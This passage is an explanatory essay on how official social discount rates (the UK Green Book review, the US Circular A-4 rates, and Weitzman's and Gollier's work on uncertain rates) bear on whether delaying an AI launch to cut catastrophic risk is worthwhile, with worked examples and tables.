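The Treasury commissioned their review partly out of concern that 3.5% undervalued the long-term benefits of "transformational" investments, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026). Freeman and Groom lowered expected growth to 1.5% and raised η to 1.25. They kept pure time preference at 0.5% and subtracted another 0.5% for rare economic disasters, since the fear of a deep slump makes people want to save more. That gives

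0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They settled on 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. They then added 1 percentage point because a typical public project brings the most benefit when the economy is doing well and extra money does less good.

The University of York (2026) reports that Chancellor John Healey confirmed the 3% headline rate in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to look at the rate again every five years.

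The next table compares the old schedule with the one Freeman and Groom recommended. Each rate applies only to the years in its row. Their "social insurance" rate is for projects whose benefits come mainly in a disaster.

| Years from now | Before October 2026 | Recommended standard rate | Recommended social insurance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31 to 75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
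| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Present value of £100 in 100 years | £5 | £8 | £34 |

The British rate is meant to measure how much less a benefit is worth to society if it comes later. Before 2003, HM Treasury used the return the money could have earned in the private sector.

### Health, disasters and transformations

Until the review, Britain discounted health at a separate rate of 1.5%, on the grounds that people do not value a year of good health less as they become richer. Under the guidance for flood defences, *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, analysts applied 1.5% to risks to life, mental health and the emergency services, and 3.5% to the rest of the same project.

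Freeman and Groom would end the separate health rate. Analysts would convert each year's health benefits into money, raise the price of health as incomes grow, and then discount as usual. If the price rises by 2% a year, a 3% rate on money is equivalent to about 1% on health. Hayden Holmes suggests in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* that even this rate may be too high. People cannot save health as they save money, and he thinks many would accept slightly worse health today for better health later in life.

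The social insurance rate would suit AI safety research that limits a severe accident most people survive, much as it suits preparing for pandemics, which is Freeman and Groom's main example. It fits extinction less well. The argument for the low rate is that money does more good when society is poor, which doesn't apply if no one survives. A safer launch mainly protects the lives themselves, which an analyst has to value separately.

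An analyst who applied the same reasoning to AI's other effects would discount the consumption lost by waiting at more than 3% and the disasters that waiting might prevent at a low rate.

But Freeman and Groom would not use a standard rate for such a decision. They recommend calculating the welfare effects directly for transformational projects, which they note may change the economy's growth rate, and for benefits more than 125 years away. For irreversible environmental losses, they prefer methods that put a value on keeping options open. A launch that goes wrong is also irreversible, and waiting keeps open the option to launch later.

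### The American rates

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses a document called Circular A-4 to tell agencies how to evaluate regulations. The 2003 version calls for two calculations, one at a 3% discount rate and one at 7%.

The 3% rate is roughly what long-term government bonds had paid after inflation over the previous thirty years. OMB used it to represent how ordinary savers trade consumption now against consumption later. The 7% rate is an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private capital, and is suited to regulations that mainly displace private investment. If a rule takes $100 out of a business that would have earned 7% on it, society loses that return.

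A pause in AI would keep some investors out of data centres, but they could put much of their money elsewhere, where it would still earn a return. The 7% rate also includes a reward for risk and the taxes companies pay on their profits, neither of which is a reason to care less about someone's welfare in 2035 than in 2032.

In November 2023, OMB replaced both figures with a single rate of 2%, based on more recent bond yields. The rate declined gradually for effects in the distant future, and agencies were to account for lost investment separately. In January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 circular, which brought back 3% and 7%. The 2003 circular also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations.

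### A three-year delay at official rates

Suppose that a three-year delay would cut launch risk from 10% to 7%. No official document contains this example. It applies the delay formula from the simple launch model. Solving the formula for the discount rate gives

d = (1/3) × ln((0.93 − w) / (0.90 − w))

and the delay is worthwhile at any welfare discount rate below d. If life before launch is worth nothing beside life after it (w = 0), the limit is 1.1%. It is 2.4% if life before launch is worth half as much, and 17.7% if it is worth six-sevenths as much. The last case matches Jones's formula with η = 2 and unlimited wealth after launch.

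The table shows how much the delay would raise or lower the total value of the future, compared with launching immediately.

| Rate applied to welfare | Where the rate comes from | w = 0 | w = 1/2 | w = 6/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | UK pure time preference | +1.8% | +2.6% | +3.2% |
| 1.5% | former UK health rate | −1.2% | +1.2% | +3.0% |
| 2% | US rate from 2023 to 2025 | −2.6% | +0.6% | +2.9% |
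| 3% | UK headline rate, lower US rate | −5.4% | −0.7% | +2.6% |
| 7% | higher US rate | −15.6% | −5.4% | +1.8% |

If AI would only make people richer, and η is 2, every official discount rate supports the delay. The rates start to give different verdicts when life after launch would be much better than that. At w = 1/2, the 2023 American rate supports waiting and the 2003 rates support launching, so President Trump's order would have reversed the verdict for an agency that applied the rates this way.

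But an agency should not apply these rates this way, because they are rates for discounting money. Only 0.5 percentage points of Britain's new 3% rate are pure time preference. At 0.5%, the delay is worthwhile in every column, and adding a 0.1% extinction hazard would not change that.

The British reform therefore matters more for AI than the half-point cut suggests. The cut from 3.5% to 3% changes none of the verdicts in the table, but Freeman and Groom also reinterpret the 1% for catastrophic risk as a reward for economic risk. This lowers the part of the rate that applies to welfare from 1.5% to 0.5%, which makes the delay worthwhile even if life before launch has no value.

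These verdicts also depend on the assumed safety progress. If three years of research cut the risk only from 10% to 9%, the limits would fall to 0.4%, 0.8% and 7.0%. Even the British rate of pure time preference would be too high for the delay to be worthwhile at w = 0. Whether three years would remove three percentage points of risk or only one is much less certain than the discount rate officials use.

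### When the right rate is uncertain

When economists disagree about the discount rate, they should average the present values at each possible rate, because present values are what they care about. Martin Weitzman showed in a 1998 paper, *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, that averaging the rates themselves gives the wrong answer.

Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A benefit of £100 in fifty years is worth £61 today at the lower rate and £3 at the higher, or £32 on average. At the average rate of 4%, it would be worth only £14.

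| Years until a £100 benefit | Average of its values at 1% and 7% | Value at 4% | Single rate that gives the average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £71 | £68 | 3.5% |
| 50 | £32 | £14 | 2.3% |
| 100 | £19 | £2 | 1.7% |
| 200 | £7 | £0.04 | 1.4% |

The last column falls towards 1% because the high rate soon makes the benefit almost worthless, so nearly all of its expected value comes from the case where the rate is low. An uncertain extinction hazard has the same effect, which is why a small chance of a safe future contributes so much of the expected value. In 2001 Weitzman published a survey of more than 2,000 economists, whose preferred rates averaged about 4%. He treated their disagreement as uncertainty and proposed rates that start at 4% and fall to zero after 300 years.

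A one-year delay reduces the value of a perpetual flow of benefits by about 1.7% if the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, compared with 3.9% at the average rate of 4%. The flow is worth 100 years' benefits at 1% but only 14 at 7%, so the 1% case accounts for seven eighths of the expected value. In that case, a year's delay loses only 1% of the value.

Uncertainty about the discount rate can change the verdict on the three-year delay. With w at one half, the delay lowers the value of the future by 2.1% if the rate is 4%, but raises it by 1.0% if the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%.

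The economist Christian Gollier noted that the same method seems to give the opposite result if people average future values. Over 200 years, £100 grows to about £730 at 1%, or £75 million at 7%. The average is about £38 million, equivalent to a yearly rate of 6.6%, which would imply that the distant future should get nearly the highest possible rate. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the conflict in 2010 by accounting for how little good a pound does in a world made rich by two centuries of 7% returns. With that adjustment, both methods give a rate that falls over time, provided that high or low returns tend to last.

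Averaging across discount rates works best for uncertainty about the future economy. When people disagree about pure time preference, there may be no true rate to discover. Averaging is then a compromise between moral views, and an impatient person could reasonably object that it gives most of the influence to patient people because they see more at stake.

The UK was one of the first countries to adopt falling discount rates, in 2003, but British history gives them only modest support. Freeman and Groom examined consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and too brief to justify much of a decline. The possibility of a lasting slowdown does justify one. Many of the people they surveyed expect growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. Their model lowers the discount rate by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years.

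Using the recommended schedule instead of a constant 3% rate makes little difference to an AI delay, because most of the value still comes in the first few decades. If the stream of benefits is constant and the schedule's last rate continues forever, the loss from a one-year delay is 2.7% under the schedule and 2.9% at a constant 3%. British data since 1830 also include no period of 10% growth, so a model built on them can't represent the uncertainty that AI adds.

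### Paying for safety without counting future generations

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that a government could give distant generations no weight and still find that protecting people from AI is worth a great deal. They object that the usual argument from future generations would justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, which democratic voters would not accept. Standard cost-benefit analysis, which counts what present citizens would pay for their own safety, already supports spending far more than governments do now.

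"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" describes a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the US less than $400 billion over a decade. The paper estimates that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

The discount rate has little effect on this argument, as a rough calculation shows. American agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, which is what people will together pay to prevent one expected death. If the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points prevents 330,000 expected deaths, worth $3.3 trillion. Even if the whole benefit came ten years after the spending, it would be worth $2.5 trillion at a 3% discount rate and $1.7 trillion at 7%. The package would cost more than it was worth only if the rate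 exceeded 23%.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. He starts from the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. The usual value of a statistical life implies that a person would pay more than a full year's income to avoid a 1% risk of death. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of income a year.

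The 5% figure is calculated without discounting. If the danger came only at the end of the twenty years, the justified spending would be about 3.7% a year at a discount rate of 3%, and 2.4% at 7%. The discount rate matters less here than whether the spending would work, because these figures apply only if it removes the whole risk. Jones's model allows for spending that is only partly effective. In most of the cases he considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, or about $300 billion for the US, even if no value is placed on future generations.

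Both papers concern spending that might make AI safer without postponing it. A delay would instead cause people to miss benefits from AI. The papers' method still helps to judge a delay, because it puts a dollar value on the added safety. At $10 million per statistical life, removing three percentage points of extinction risk is worth about $300,000 to each American alive today.

### How ordinary rates exaggerate lost consumption

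Whether a three-year delay is worth $300,000 a person depends on how an analyst values the growth that people miss. In this example, the average American consumes $40,000 a year and will live another forty years. Consumption grows at 2% a year before launch and 10% a year after a successful launch, and AI does not lengthen lives. The next table shows the loss per person from launching three years later, assuming the launch succeeds.

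| Method | Loss per person |
|---|---|
| Consumption discounted at 3% | $1.9 million |
| Consumption discounted at 7% | $650,000 |
| Welfare discounted at 1%, with η = 2 | $82,000 |

At either US government rate, 3% or 7%, the delay looks like a serious mistake, while under the welfare calculation it is well worth having. Consumption after launch grows faster than either rate, so the dollars lost to the delay add up for decades, even though people are by then so rich that those dollars would hardly improve their lives. The 3% rate is the worse guide because it discounts those later losses less.

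If η is 1 instead of 2, the loss in the welfare calculation rises to about $300,000, and the delay only breaks even for people alive today.

### How ordinary rates shrink the long future

Official rates also overstate the loss from waiting when the benefits would last far into the future. A three-year delay loses 8.5% of the value of a permanent stream of benefits at a discount rate of 3% a year, but 1.5% at a rate of 0.5%. If those benefits are years of life, the 8.5% figure is several times too large.

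The distant future counts for little at the rates government departments use. With a constant stream of benefits, everything more than 125 years away makes up about 5% of the total under the recommended British schedule, if the last rate continues, compared with 54% at a rate of 0.5%. Since 2018, British calculations of present value have stopped at 125 years, which leaves out all later benefits. This cutoff is sensible for a bridge, which will have collapsed or needed rebuilding by then, but it removes most of the loss from extinction.

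A planner who counts future people should therefore be suspicious of an analysis that favours launching AI at a 3% discount rate. An analysis that favours waiting at that rate is much stronger evidence, because a lower rate would only strengthen the case for waiting, unless AI would end some other danger that people face in the meantime.

### How ordinary rates shrink longer lives

If AI lengthens lives, people who die during a delay would miss years of life far in the future. Ordinary discount rates give those years almost no weight, so they can understate the harm of delay.

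The next table applies Bostrom's assumptions to the three-year delay. It counts only people alive today and assumes their quality of life stays the same. One column uses his model's 2.5% yearly death rate before launch, and the other uses the actual world rate of about 0.8%.

| Rate applied to years of life | Effect of the delay if 2.5% die each year | Effect if 0.8% die each year |
|---|---|---|
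| 0% | −3.9% | +1.1% |
| 0.5% | −3.7% | +1.2% |
| 3% | −2.9% | +1.9% |
| 7% | −1.8% | +2.8% |

In both columns, a higher discount rate makes the delay look better. With the 2.5% death rate, waiting reduces each person's life expectancy by 49 years, undiscounted. At a 7% discount rate, the same loss has a present value of about twelve weeks of life.

Whether the delay benefits existing people still depends here on the death rate, not on any official discount rate. The 0.8% figure is more accurate for the whole population over three years, so the delay probably benefits existing people on average, though by less than an analyst using 3% or 7% would conclude.

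The old and the sick lose heavily from the three-year delay at any discount rate a government uses. For someone with a 10% chance of dying each year, the delay lowers the value of their future by 23% without discounting and by 19% at a 7% discount rate. A department that reported only the national total would miss these losses, and using a lower discount rate would not correct the omission.
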